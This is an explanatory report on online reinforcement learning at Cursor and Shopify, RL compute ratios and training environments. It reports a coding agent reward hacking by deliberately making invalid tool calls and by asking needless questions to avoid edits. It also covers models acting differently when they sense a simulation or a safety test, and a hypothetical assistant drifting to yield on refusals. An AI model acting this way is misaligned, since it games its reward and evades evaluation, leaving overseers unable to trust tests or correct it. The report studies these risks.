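Shopify retrains a model daily on live traffic, which an outsider could easily mistake for training on users' reactions. A grader scores the model's work on tasks from merchants, so users' reactions don't directly set the reward. Merchants do have some indirect influence, because Shopify recommends checking a grader against past experiments on what kept users engaged.

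### Cursor Tab

Cursor has published the fullest account of online reinforcement learning in a commercial product. It began with Tab, the feature in its code editor that predicts a programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) explains that the model runs whenever a user types a character or moves the cursor, and handles over 400 million requests a day. If the model is confident enough, the editor shows a suggestion, which the user can accept by pressing the Tab key.

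Code-completion tools have difficulty knowing when to suggest nothing. In 2022 an outside programmer found that GitHub Copilot used a separate filter, which scored each suggestion on 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid those that scored below 15 per cent. Cursor, a rival product, instead trained its Tab model to withhold suggestions, using a reward based on what users did.

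In Jain's simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40 per cent chance of acceptance earns an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10 per cent chance earns −0.15. A model that maximises this reward therefore makes a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance exceeds 25 per cent. Cursor's real reward also accounts for the length of a suggestion and the possibility of jumping to another place in the code.

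The training method relies on the policy gradient theorem, which gives the direction in which to adjust the weights θ to raise the average reward J:

∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a)]

Here s is the state of the user's code, a is what the model does, π is the probability that the model does it, and R is the reward. A larger reward or penalty produces a larger adjustment.

The formula holds only if the actions come from the model the developer is currently updating. After an update, the earlier suggestions came from a slightly different model, so Cursor has to release the new version to users and collect fresh data before the next update. Releasing the model and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours at the time. The need for fresh data is the main reason frequent changes to a served model can be a sign of online reinforcement learning.

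Cursor reported that its new Tab model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. If the 28 per cent is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the benefit was almost entirely that they had fewer to reject. For example, if users had accepted 30 per cent of the old model's suggestions, rejections would have fallen from 700 to about 487 for every 1,000 suggestions the old model made. Cursor's report does not give the original acceptance rate or show how much of the improvement came from online training.

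### Composer's five-hour loop

Tab makes short suggestions that the user judges almost immediately. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described a similar method for Composer, Cursor's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands over many steps.

The loop starts when Cursor serves users a checkpoint, a saved version of the model's weights. Software in the editor records how users respond. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions, converts the responses into rewards and computes an update to all the weights. It then runs its test suites on the updated model to check that it hasn't become significantly worse, and releases it if the results are good. The loop takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. The signal is noisy, and each update needs a large batch of data.

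An improved version of Composer 1.5 did slightly better in an A/B test, in which a company gives different users different versions and compares the results. Its edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the model responded 10.3 per cent faster. If users had previously sent a dissatisfied message in 100 of every 1,000 sessions, the new figure would be about 97. Jackson and colleagues don't give sample sizes or margins of error. The first two measures may also resemble the rewards that Cursor trained on. If so, the test shows that the model got better at earning its reward, but gives less evidence that it became more useful.

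The loop also produced two cases of reward hacking. In one, Cursor originally discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed request to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not earn a negative reward. If success earned 1 and failure −1, a task with a 30 per cent chance of success would be worth −0.4 on average, so having the example discarded would be better. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

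In the other case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made. Because Composer received no penalty for code it hadn't written, it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Without a change, it would have made far fewer edits. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise it. Jain's simplified reward for Tab creates a similar incentive, since showing nothing earns zero. That is useful in a tool that should often show nothing, but it rewards an agent asked to write code for avoiding the work.

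Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users notice that their work isn't getting done. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a model that earns more of it must be better. The argument depends heavily on that condition. They report that monitoring caught the clarifying questions. Users can also reward behaviour that is bad for them, which may be what happened with OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update.

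### Why Cursor doesn't rely on users alone

Cursor values real users because a programmer is harder to simulate than a computer. A model trained to play the user would make its own mistakes, and Composer would learn to adapt to them. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, an interview about Composer 2, Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for the model, adds that models can sometimes tell they are in a simulated environment and then try tricks they wouldn't use with real customers.

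Even so, Cursor does most of its training in simulation. The comparison method described earlier needs several attempts at the same task, and Cursor can run 16 or 128 of them in simulation but gets only one from a real user's request. A bad attempt in the product can annoy a customer, whereas in simulation it only wastes some computing time. Cassano also says that live training leaves processors idle for long periods, because each update has to wait for user responses to the latest model.

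The biggest limitation of live training is that people won't use a bad model, so they won't generate the feedback that would improve it. Cassano says Cursor therefore teaches reasoning and tool use in simulation first. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, the company that supplied much of the computing infrastructure, calls live training the "cherry on top". An outsider who finds that a developer trains on live users therefore can't conclude from this that users supply much of its reward mix.

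Outsiders also can't easily tell whether live training has continued. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, credits the new model's improvement to harder simulated tasks, 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, and written hints at the points where the model went wrong. In one kind of task, an agent deletes a feature from a working program, Composer has to rebuild it, and tests determine the reward. The announcement doesn't mention rewards from users but, as with the Composer 2 report, that doesn't show that Cursor had stopped using them.

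### How much the outward signs prove

A detailed statement by the company is the best evidence available. Cursor's account gives the interval between updates, the response it measured and the mistakes it made, which are details a company is unlikely to invent. The account still leaves out a lot, and Cassano would not describe the reward signal when the interviewer asked about it. A vague statement is much weaker evidence, because a claim that a product "learns from its users" could refer to any of the four practices.

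How often a model changes is, in theory, a good sign of whether it is trained on live use, but this is difficult to observe. An outsider can send a product the same prompts every day and look for changes in its answers, but answers can vary even when the weights stay the same. Dzhulgakov explains that computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them, and that these differences can grow as they pass through a large model. The outsider would have to measure that normal variation, then rule out changes to the model's instructions, its tools or the system that chooses which model answers. Cursor released its Composer checkpoints behind Auto, the setting in which Cursor picks the model, so users would not have seen a new name.

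The earlier illustration used a likelihood ratio of 30 for a developer replacing its model several times a day, assuming the outsider knew the weights had changed. Suppose the outsider can see only that the answers have changed, and that this happens with 90 per cent of developers that use live data heavily and 50 per cent of other developers. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.8, and a starting probability of 20 per cent rises only to 31 per cent.

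Update frequency may also become a weaker sign of training on live use. Composer's users currently respond within about an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background and hear from users every few hours or less often. Cassano expects Cursor to lengthen the interval between updates as tasks get longer. A developer could therefore update its model less often even as its rewards depend more on real results. If a developer sells a fixed, dated version of its model, that is fairly good evidence that this version isn't learning online, although the version in its chat application still could be.

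Terms of service are easier to check. In August 2025, Anthropic changed its terms so that it could train on consumers' chats and coding sessions unless they declined. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presents this as giving users a choice. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025), an entry in a public archive of such changes, points out that Anthropic had previously used this data only if people actively agreed. The change covered the Free, Pro and Max plans, including Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, when used through those plans. It did not cover business, government or education customers, or companies that use Claude through its API.

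For users who allow training, Anthropic also extended storage from 30 days to five years. This suggests training on stored conversations more than online reinforcement learning, because a loop like Cursor's uses its data within hours and would not need more than 30 days. Five years of storage is useful for training several generations of models and for improving misuse detection. Anthropic lists misuse detection among its purposes, along with better coding, analysis and reasoning in future models, but does not say how the data would contribute to a reward.

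OpenAI and Google also trained on consumers' chats in 2025 unless users changed a setting. This permission is weak evidence of rewards from users, because a company would want it anyway; chats can also serve as test cases or as examples for an abuse detector. Exclusions are more informative. If a developer's contracts rule out training on business customers' data, any live training on conversations must rely mainly on consumers' chats.

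Feedback buttons are even weaker evidence that a model is trained on live use, because a thumbs-down may go to a preference model, a list of bugs or an internal report. A lack of buttons is also weak evidence that it isn't. Tab learned from a key that users already pressed, and Composer could learn from whether an edit stayed in the code, so neither needed a rating button.

A/B tests are routine in software, and Cursor used one to measure the result of its training rather than to compute the reward. But a developer that repeatedly A/B tests several versions of a model and keeps the one users like best is selecting for users' approval, even if all of its reinforcement learning uses closed rewards.

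### Whether any flagship model learns online

As of December 2026, no frontier developer appears to have said publicly that it trains its flagship general-purpose model by online reinforcement learning. The closest claim came from Elon Musk, whose company xAI, now SpaceXAI, makes the Grok models. According to BASENOR's *Grok 4.2 Public Beta Live* (2026), a post on a retailer's blog, Musk announced in February that the new model would improve weekly through real-world use and user feedback. BASENOR's *Grok 4.20 Is Live* (2026) dates the second numbered test version to 3 March, two weeks after the first, and reports that Musk confirmed the weekly schedule later that month.

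Weekly updates based on feedback could come from online reinforcement learning or from engineers reading complaints and fixing what they can. xAI had previously described its process in the second way. After Grok posted antisemitic remarks in July 2025, the company said in a statement reported by CBS News that its millions of users let it quickly find where training needed improvement and update the model.

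SpaceXAI is also the frontier developer with the easiest access to a live-training system. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it trained Grok 4.5, its July 2026 model, alongside Cursor. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026), and renamed the product Grok Build on 30 November. Handy AI's newsletter *Model Drop* reports that Grok 4.5's training included trillions of tokens of programmers' interactions with code and tools. Those interactions were stored data, and the programmers' reactions may not have determined any reward.

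SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* says the company used reinforcement learning on "human and synthetic reward signals". The human signals could have come from paid raters, Cursor's customers or both. For Grok 4.7, a later joint model, Cursor describes a longer run of reinforcement learning weighted towards problems that take many hours, but it doesn't say what produced the reward either.

Many observers say that deployed frontier models don't learn from use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's January essay *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the models behind Claude and ChatGPT as frozen between updates. Shopify makes the same point when explaining why it trains its own model, and S&P Global (2026) wrote in February that most deployed generative AI systems do not update their weights while answering users.

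These descriptions of normal practice come from people outside the frontier laboratories and aren't based on inspection. The Oxford essay acknowledges that developers disclose little about how often they update their models. S&P Global's point is also compatible with Cursor's loop, in which each checkpoint stays fixed while it serves users, but training happens separately and can produce a new checkpoint several times a day.

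Specialists nonetheless think continuous learning is some way off. In *Scaling up Continual Learning*, Malde (2026) calls the present stage "pseudo-continual" because developers collect data from live use but train on it in separate batches. Malde founded Trajectory, which sells tools for this kind of training, so he has little reason to understate what is possible. He reports that one promising method became unstable at around 120 billion parameters when tasks involved 50 to 100 tool calls, though he also describes fixes.

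The practice is spreading among companies with narrower products. Inc. Russia reports that Trajectory has raised $45 million, and that its customers connect an open-weight model to their own application and retrain it on the results. *Learning on the job* (Feng, 2026) explains that training inside a real workflow removes the need to simulate it, but that the developer can't replay an interaction to see what would have happened if the model had acted differently.

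### Why learning in use undermines safety tests

If a frontier developer adopted online reinforcement learning, its pre-release safety tests would become less reliable. The Oxford essay explains that developers now train a model, freeze it, test it and release it, so the public uses the same model that was tested. If a government institute finds that the model refuses to help with weapons, that finding applies to the released model. If the weights kept changing after release, the institute's report would describe an earlier version that the public no longer uses.

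The essay describes an imaginary coding assistant that learns from its users for six months. Conversations with security researchers teach it ways to exploit software that it didn't know when evaluators tested it. Most users who object to its refusals have legitimate reasons, so it learns to give way when people push back. It may also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions typical of a safety test and answer those more cautiously. All of this can happen without anyone attacking the assistant. New learning can also overwrite its safety training, which is stored in the same weights as everything else.

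This argument is hypothetical, and the essay presents no experiment. Cursor's practice also differs from the imaginary case because Cursor tests every checkpoint before releasing it. Those tests look for significant regressions, but Jackson and colleagues don't say whether the tests cover dangerous capabilities or refusals. Outside evaluators would struggle to keep up with a release every five hours, since a two-week evaluation would finish about 67 versions after the one it examined.

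Small changes could also add up. If each new version has to score within 0.1 points of its predecessor on a test of refusals, the score could fall by 6.7 points over 67 updates without any version failing. Comparing each version with the one that evaluators originally approved would catch this. The Oxford essay similarly proposes that regulators limit how far a model may drift from its tested state and require a new evaluation if it goes further.

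The essay also suggests separating the parts of a model that encode safety behaviour from those that learn, and monitoring the internal mechanisms behind refusals after each update, though it notes that the tools for this don't exist yet. A more practical proposal is to require developers to keep detailed logs of what their models learned from deployment. These logs could show which user responses a developer had turned into rewards, but outsiders would benefit only if the developer or the regulator published them.

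## How much computing goes into reinforcement learning compared with pretraining

Developers occasionally reveal how much computing power they use for reinforcement learning relative to pretraining. From that ratio and a few assumptions, outsiders can estimate how many episodes a model was trained on. The estimate can rule out reward sources that are too slow to have scored that many episodes, but it can't identify which source the developer used.

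### What counts towards the ratio

The basic ratio is the number of arithmetic operations used in reinforcement learning divided by the number used in pretraining. Two people can calculate very different ratios for the same developer if they count different things.

A comparison can include or leave out the computing used to generate episodes. Pretraining uses text that already exists, whereas in reinforcement learning the model has to write each episode before it can learn from it. Writing a token takes about two operations for each active parameter, meaning each parameter the model uses for that token. Many large models use only a small share of their parameters at a time. For example, the *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives Cursor's model 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. Learning from a token takes about three times as many operations as writing it, because the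 training program runs the episode through the model forwards and then backwards. Generation therefore accounts for about a quarter of the operations.

Reinforcement learning takes up a larger share of chip time than of operations. The model writes tokens one after another, and the chips spend much of that time waiting for data from memory (*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, 2026, a post on a personal website). In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an Epoch AI study, Denain and Wu (2026) assumed that chips reach 15 to 35 per cent of their peak speed in pretraining. For reinforcement learning, their main text gives 5 to 20 per cent and their appendix gives 1 to 10 per cent. If a developer performed equal numbers of operations in the two stages, with chip speeds at the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, reinforcement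 learning would take 70 per cent of the chip time under the main text's assumption and 88 per cent under the appendix's.

Outsiders also have to decide how to count the pretraining compute of a base model that a developer uses more than once. Kourabi and Patel (2026), writing in an industry newsletter, report that OpenAI built its reasoning models o1 and o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base, GPT-4o. If they are right, an outsider could count all of GPT-4o's pretraining compute toward each of these models, divide it among them, or count it only in the year it was used. Under the last method, the ratio of reinforcement learning compute to pretraining compute is undefined for any year in which a developer builds new models only from an old base, because it does no pretraining that year.

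Experiments are the largest item that most accounts leave out. Before the final run that produces a released model, developers try out ideas at smaller scales, generate synthetic data and train models that they never release. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and Denain and Wu estimated that only 9.6 per cent of it, roughly $480 million, went to final runs. For two smaller Chinese developers, the share was 22.6 per cent at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai. MiniMax spent $141 million and Z.ai spent $216 million, each over a period of a year, according to figures they disclosed when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

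The estimates have wide margins of error. About 40 per cent of MiniMax's training cost came from one video model, Hailuo 02, and Denain and Wu could only place its cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share would fall to about 12 per cent. The figures also measure spending, and because chips sit idle more often during experiments, final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations than of the money. A final run here includes both pretraining and everything after it, so the study doesn't show how much of the compute went to reinforcement learning.

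A hypothetical example shows how much these choices matter. A developer pretrains one base model with 100 units of compute, then builds model A from it with 20 units of reinforcement learning and model B with 60. Its chips run at 5 per cent of peak speed when generating episodes and 25 per cent otherwise. Final runs use a tenth of all its compute, and three-quarters of its experiments concern reinforcement learning.

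| What the outsider counts | Reinforcement learning divided by pretraining |
|---|---|
| Model B, learning step only, in operations | 0.45 |
| Model B, including generation, in operations | 0.6 |
| Both models against the shared base, in operations | 0.8 |
| Model B, including generation, in chip time | 1.2 |
| Both models and all experiments, in operations | 2.6 |

The second row is the most useful for tracking rewards. Experiments don't change the released model's weights, so their rewards usually can't shape its behaviour directly. StepFun is one exception, because it trained its released model to imitate earlier ones. Counting operations also makes it easier to work out the number of episodes. Developers rarely say which version of the ratio they mean.

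### What developers have disclosed

OpenAI has published relative figures for its early reasoning models. When it released o3 in April 2025, it showed the model's scores rising during training, on a scale that continued from o1's. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale*, Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, takes o3's reinforcement-learning compute to be about ten times o1's. He notes that OpenAI had removed the absolute numbers from its o1 charts, but that observers widely believed even o3's reinforcement learning used far less than the roughly 10^25 operations spent on pretraining. As an illustration, he supposes that reinforcement learning added 1 per cent to pretraining compute for o1 and 10 per cent for o3.

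In July 2025, xAI's launch video for Grok 4 included a chart that showed reinforcement learning using about as much compute as pretraining. The chart had no numbers, and xAI did not explain what it had counted. In November 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached the same point but were probably close.

Cursor has since published figures for three versions of its coding model. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (February 2026) reported that Cursor had scaled reinforcement learning twentyfold on the same pretrained model it had used for Composer 1. It also reported that post-training, which covers every stage after pretraining, used more compute than pretraining that model. If nearly all the post-training compute went to reinforcement learning, the ratio of reinforcement learning to pretraining compute was above 1 for Composer 1.5 and above 0.05 for Composer 1.

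Cursor's Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 both start from Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog, quotes a March post in which Cursor's Lee Robinson wrote that about a quarter of the compute spent on the final Composer 2 model came from the base and the rest from Cursor's own training. Cursor's product page puts the company's share at 85 per cent for Composer 2.5. Cursor's own training therefore used about three times as much compute as the base for Composer 2 and 5.7 times as much for Composer 2.5, an increase of about 90 per cent, assuming Cursor measured both the same way.

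Cursor's 85 per cent of the compute includes continued pretraining of Kimi K2.5 on code as well as reinforcement learning. The main text of its technical report on Composer 2 describes both stages but does not divide the compute between them. If continued pretraining took half of Cursor's share, reinforcement learning used about three-quarters as much compute as all the pretraining combined, and if it took a tenth, more than three times as much. The base model's 15 per cent may also include some reinforcement learning by Moonshot.

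Cursor's ratio may be much higher than that of a company that pretrains its own general-purpose models, because Cursor trains a specialised model on someone else's base. In May 2026, Cursor announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute, but did not say how the compute would be divided between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

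Outsiders can more easily detect growth in reinforcement learning compute once it is already large relative to pretraining compute. In Ord's illustration, a tenfold rise in reinforcement learning compute from o1 to o3 increased the total compute for a model by only 9 per cent, which a developer could do without buying noticeably more chips. If reinforcement learning already used as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold rise would increase the total 5.5 times, from 2 units to 11. A developer couldn't easily hide growth on that scale from people who track data centres, but those trackers would still have to work out how much of it went to reinforcement learning rather than to serving customers.

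### How much a long episode teaches

A model can learn different amounts from pretraining and reinforcement learning even when both use the same amount of compute. Ord argued in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that reinforcement learning on long tasks gives a model very little information for the compute it uses. He measures information in bits, where one bit is what someone learns from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

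In pretraining, the model predicts a token and then finds out what it was. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, which is therefore the most that a token can teach. Later in training the model can guess many tokens from the context, and Ord estimates that each one then provides about 3 bits. In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, the model writes the whole episode and only finds out whether it succeeded. If its chance of success is p, the average information in bits is

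H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit when the model succeeds half the time, 0.47 bits when it succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and 0.08 bits when it succeeds 1 per cent of the time.

For an episode of 10,000 tokens, the maximum is 0.0001 bits per token, or 30,000 times less than in late pretraining. For an episode of a million tokens, it is three million times less. Ord considers a million tokens realistic for the hardest tasks. METR, which measures how long a task AI models can complete, let o3 use about 16 million tokens on each task in its tests. On tasks that take people an hour and a half, o3 succeeded about half the time. Ord guesses that o3 wrote about a million of those tokens and mostly read the rest.

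Ord notes that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that a model might fall short of them in either kind of training. He adds that a reward giving partial credit can carry more than one bit. Bits also differ in value, since a task's result is nearly always relevant to that task, while the exact wording of a hasty internet comment is relevant to very little. He suggests that reinforcement learning gives a model great depth in the areas it trains on, and that the shortage of information shows up as a lack of improvement in other areas.

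*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* describes initially agreeing with Ord but finding the success of reinforcement learning hard to explain on that view. Reinforcement learning can take a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred or thousand updates, and sometimes produces strong gains in ten, while pretraining does nothing comparable. The post's best evidence is a comparison with supervised fine-tuning on a model's own successful attempts. This fine-tuning gives the model information about every token, so it should work much better than reinforcement learning if bits per token were what mattered, but in practice it does worse.

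The post's author speculates, without reporting a new experiment, that the few bits from reinforcement learning all concern success at the task, whereas most of the bits from pretraining concern things that make no difference to it. The author agrees with Ord that reinforcement learning provides too little information to teach a model something like language from nothing. It works when the base model already succeeds some of the time and needs only a small adjustment. This is one reason Cursor and others do continued pretraining, which exposes a model to large amounts of text resembling the later tasks.

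Cursor continued pretraining a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, for three different amounts of compute, then gave each version the same reinforcement learning for the same number of steps. The versions that had become better at predicting code earned higher rewards. Three versions of one model is a small sample, but the result suggests that extra pretraining can substitute for some reinforcement learning. A low ratio of reinforcement learning compute to pretraining compute could therefore mean that a developer has a good base model, so it is weak evidence of how much the developer relies on rewards.

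Developers can also give a model more than one bit per episode. Cursor reports that its episodes can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and that a single final reward is a noisy guide to where the model went wrong. If its Composer model calls a tool that doesn't exist and then makes hundreds of valid calls, the mistake barely affects the reward. For Composer 2.5, Cursor inserted a short hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and recorded how the hint changed the model's probabilities for its next words. It then trained the model, without the hint, to match the changed probabilities at that point. This gives the model detailed information about many tokens. Because the method involves no score, it would not appear in any account of the reward mix.

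OpenAI's original charts for o1 showed that 100 times more reinforcement learning raised its score on a mathematics test from about 33 to 66 per cent, while giving the finished model 100 times more compute to answer with raised it from about 20 to 80 per cent. Ord concludes that matching the second improvement would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. The information argument alone doesn't explain this. If reinforcement learning were always 10,000 times less efficient than pretraining, each tenfold increase in it could still bring the same gain. For the gains to shrink, efficiency has to fall as training proceeds, for example because episodes get longer.

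Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) replied that there was too little evidence to support a figure like 10,000. The evidence consists of slopes read from a handful of points, and better algorithms can change those slopes. In one study at much smaller scale, an improved method gained more than twice as much from extra compute as a standard one. OpenAI also had little reason to use reinforcement-learning compute efficiently in o1 and o3, because that compute was a small fraction of the cost.

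Cursor's results offer a rough check, since Composer 1.5 used the same pretrained model as Composer 1 with 20 times more reinforcement learning. According to the technical report on Composer 2, Composer 1 scored 38.0 on Cursor's own benchmark and Composer 1.5 scored 44.2. Scores also rose on two public coding tests, from 40.0 to 47.9 on Terminal-Bench and from 56.9 to 65.9 on SWE-bench Multilingual. On Ord's reading of the o1 chart, a twentyfold increase would add about 21 points. Cursor's gains were smaller, but the tests are different, and Cursor also changed other things, such as training the model to summarise its own work when it ran out of context.

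The part of Ord's argument most useful for tracking rewards is that developers gain more from rewards that carry extra information as episodes get longer. A rubric with ten independent yes-or-no items can provide up to ten bits, compared with one from a unit test. A reward based on whether a month-long project succeeded provides at most one bit a month. Developers moving to longer tasks therefore have a reason to use model graders alongside or instead of final real-world outcomes.

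### From a compute budget to a number of episodes

The number of episodes follows from the budget and the cost of each one. If A is the number of active parameters and L is the number of tokens in an episode, generating the episode takes about 2AL operations and learning from it takes about 6AL. The total cost is

c = 8 × A × L

Suppose a model has 100 billion active parameters, so it needs 2 × 10^11 operations to write a token, and its episodes are 100,000 tokens long. Each episode takes 8 × 10^16 operations, or roughly 10^17, so 10^26 operations are enough for about a billion episodes. These inputs are illustrative. The 10^26 total is ten times the pretraining figure that Ord gives for the o3 generation, and the calculation leaves out the compute for graders and training environments.

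If a human expert spent half an hour scoring each episode, a billion episodes would take 500 million hours, or 250,000 working years of 2,000 hours each. A developer with 5,000 experts working full time for a year could score 2 per cent of the episodes. Experts scoring episodes one by one therefore can't have supplied most of the rewards in a run like this one.

The result depends on the ratio of reinforcement learning to pretraining compute and on episode length. For a pretraining run of 10^26 operations, the table shows how many working years experts would need to score every episode at half an hour each.

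| Episode length in tokens | Ratio of 0.01 | Ratio of 0.1 | Ratio of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 25,000 | 250,000 | 2.5 million |
| 100,000 | 2,500 | 25,000 | 250,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 250 | 2,500 | 25,000 |

If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much computing as pretraining and each episode is a million tokens long, 250 experts could do all the scoring in a year. The calculation can therefore rule out scoring by experts only when the ratio is high or the episodes are fairly short. For the same amount of computing, a developer that makes its episodes ten times longer needs a tenth as many experts.

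This assumes that a million-token episode takes no longer to grade than a short one, which is unlikely if the expert has to check the work. If grading time grows in proportion to length, at half an hour per 100,000 tokens, every row would match the middle one. An expert who judged only the finished product might take half an hour whatever the episode's length.

Episode length is hard to establish from outside. Cursor's product page gives an average of 14,286 tokens per task for Composer 2.5 on the company's benchmark. That figure probably counts only what the model writes, but the company describes training episodes of hundreds of thousands of tokens. Model size also matters. For a model with 32 billion active parameters, such as Composer 2, the same budget would cover about three times as many episodes as in the example.

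Experts can still influence far more episodes than they score themselves. An expert might write an answer key that a program uses to check thousands of attempts, or a rubric that a model grader applies to them. Experts' choices between pairs of answers could also train a preference model. In each case a machine produces the score, so the calculation does not limit how many episodes experts can influence this way.

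The supply of tasks also limits reinforcement learning. Cursor trained Composer 2 on several attempts at each task and never used the same task twice. If a developer did the same with 16 attempts per task, a billion episodes would require about 63 million tasks. Writing them by hand at two hours each would take more than 60,000 working years. A developer running that many episodes must therefore reuse tasks heavily, collect them from existing material or generate them automatically, as Cursor did with its deleted-feature tasks for Composer 2.5. Developers' payments to outside suppliers for tasks and environments are separate evidence.

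### Which sources could score a billion episodes

Automatic verifiers can handle a billion episodes. Cursor ran the training environments for Composer 2 on several clusters, each of which can start more than 500 environments a second. At that rate, one cluster could start a billion in 23 days. The number that can run at once, which Cursor puts at hundreds of thousands per cluster, is a tighter limit. If a cluster ran 200,000 at a time and each episode lasted an hour, a billion episodes would take about seven months on one cluster and less than two months on four.

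A developer with enough computing power to run the episodes also has enough to have a model score them. A grader the same size as the model being trained would use about 2 × 10^16 operations to read an entire episode, a quarter of what the episode itself uses. A grader that read only a final answer of a few thousand tokens would add less than 1 per cent.

The share of training that comes from live users is harder to estimate, because it depends on the product and the size of the run. At 400 million requests a day, Cursor's Tab model could collect a billion reactions in less than three days, but each concerns only a short suggestion. Composer's sessions are much longer. If its five-hour training loop collected 5 billion tokens from users for each update and ran all year, users would supply about 9 trillion tokens, or 9 per cent of the 100 trillion in the illustrative run. The same level of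 use could supply nearly 90 per cent of a run a tenth of that size.

Outsiders can combine an estimate of reinforcement learning compute with a usage figure to set an upper limit on how much training comes from live use. A product that handles 100,000 agent sessions a day produces about 37 million a year. If the developer trains on a billion episodes a year, live use could supply at most 4 per cent of them, even if every session were used. At 3 million sessions a day, it could supply all of them. The actual share may be lower because many customers' contracts may exclude their sessions from training.

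Training on live use also lowers the ratio of reinforcement-learning to pretraining compute, because the developer has already generated the episodes while serving customers and adds only the learning step. A developer that moved half of its episodes from simulation to live use would cut its reinforcement-learning operations by about an eighth, and probably its chip time by more, while doing the same amount of training.

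Rewards based on results from the physical world are the most tightly limited. If a laboratory experiment cost $100, running one for each of a billion episodes would cost $100 billion, and running one for 1 per cent of them would cost $1 billion. Digital outcomes such as sales or clicks cost much less to observe, but they are again limited by the number of customers.

If an outsider learned that a developer's ratio of reinforcement learning to pretraining compute had risen from 0.1 to 1 while its episodes stayed the same length, they could cut their estimate of the share of rewards that experts or laboratory experiments might individually supply by a factor of ten. The estimate for live use would depend on whether the product's traffic had also grown. The higher ratio would not help the outsider distinguish automatic verifiers from model graders, because both could score the extra episodes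 at little additional cost, so the likelihood ratio between them would be close to 1.

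## Spending on training environments, and hiring

A developer's purchases can reveal more about its reward sources than its computing budget does, because every task it buys for reinforcement learning needs a way to score the result. Reporters, investors and vendors have made some of these purchases public, and job advertisements show what kinds of people developers want to hire.

### What a purchased environment contains

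More than 35 companies have started selling training environments, according to Kourabi and Patel. Barber and Denain, writing in an Epoch AI newsletter in early 2026, describe an environment as a piece of software together with the actions a model can take in it, such as clicking buttons, running code or searching documents. Each task has an instruction, such as finding the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a copy of Airbnb, and a grader that scores the result. One copy of a website or spreadsheet program can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often has only one.

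ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, gave a fuller example in November 2026. A developer that wants its model to make better slide decks asks a vendor for a working copy of PowerPoint where the model can practise. No simple program can measure a deck's quality, so the vendor hires management consultants and designers to write a rubric or grade sample decks.

Coding environments take less building and depend more on having the right data. Vendors pay companies large sums for their code repositories, which record old bugs and how engineers fixed them. The vendor restores the code to its state before a fix, and the AI developer tests whether the model can find the fix itself. Kourabi and Patel believe that some buyers acquire defunct start-ups just for their private code. They also describe a public version, SWE-rebench, which started with 450,000 code changes from GitHub and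 kept 21,336, or about 5 per cent. To qualify, a task needed at least one test that failed before the fix, and all the failing tests had to pass after it.

Outsiders can learn more about the reward from an environment's grader than from its price. The same copy of PowerPoint could come with a program that checks whether the text fits on each slide (an automatic verifier), a language model that applies the consultants' rubric (a model grader), or a scorer trained on the designers' choices between decks (a preference model). Price depends heavily on how faithful the copy is. Kourabi and Patel estimate about $20,000 for a website copy, while one of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned around $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack. A developer could therefore spend 15 times as much on an environment and still use the same kind of reward, or change the reward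 source at little extra cost.

### What buyers and sellers report

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups, frontier developers and smaller AI laboratories. Mathematics and coding environments came first because their answers are easy to check. One interviewee thought mathematics might now be shrinking, and a founder said that mathematics tasks are easy to make but don't transfer as well to other abilities. Coding remains a major source of demand. The fastest growth seemed to be in office work, such as filing expense reports, making spreadsheets and updating customer records. Interviewees also expected longer tasks that involve several programs.

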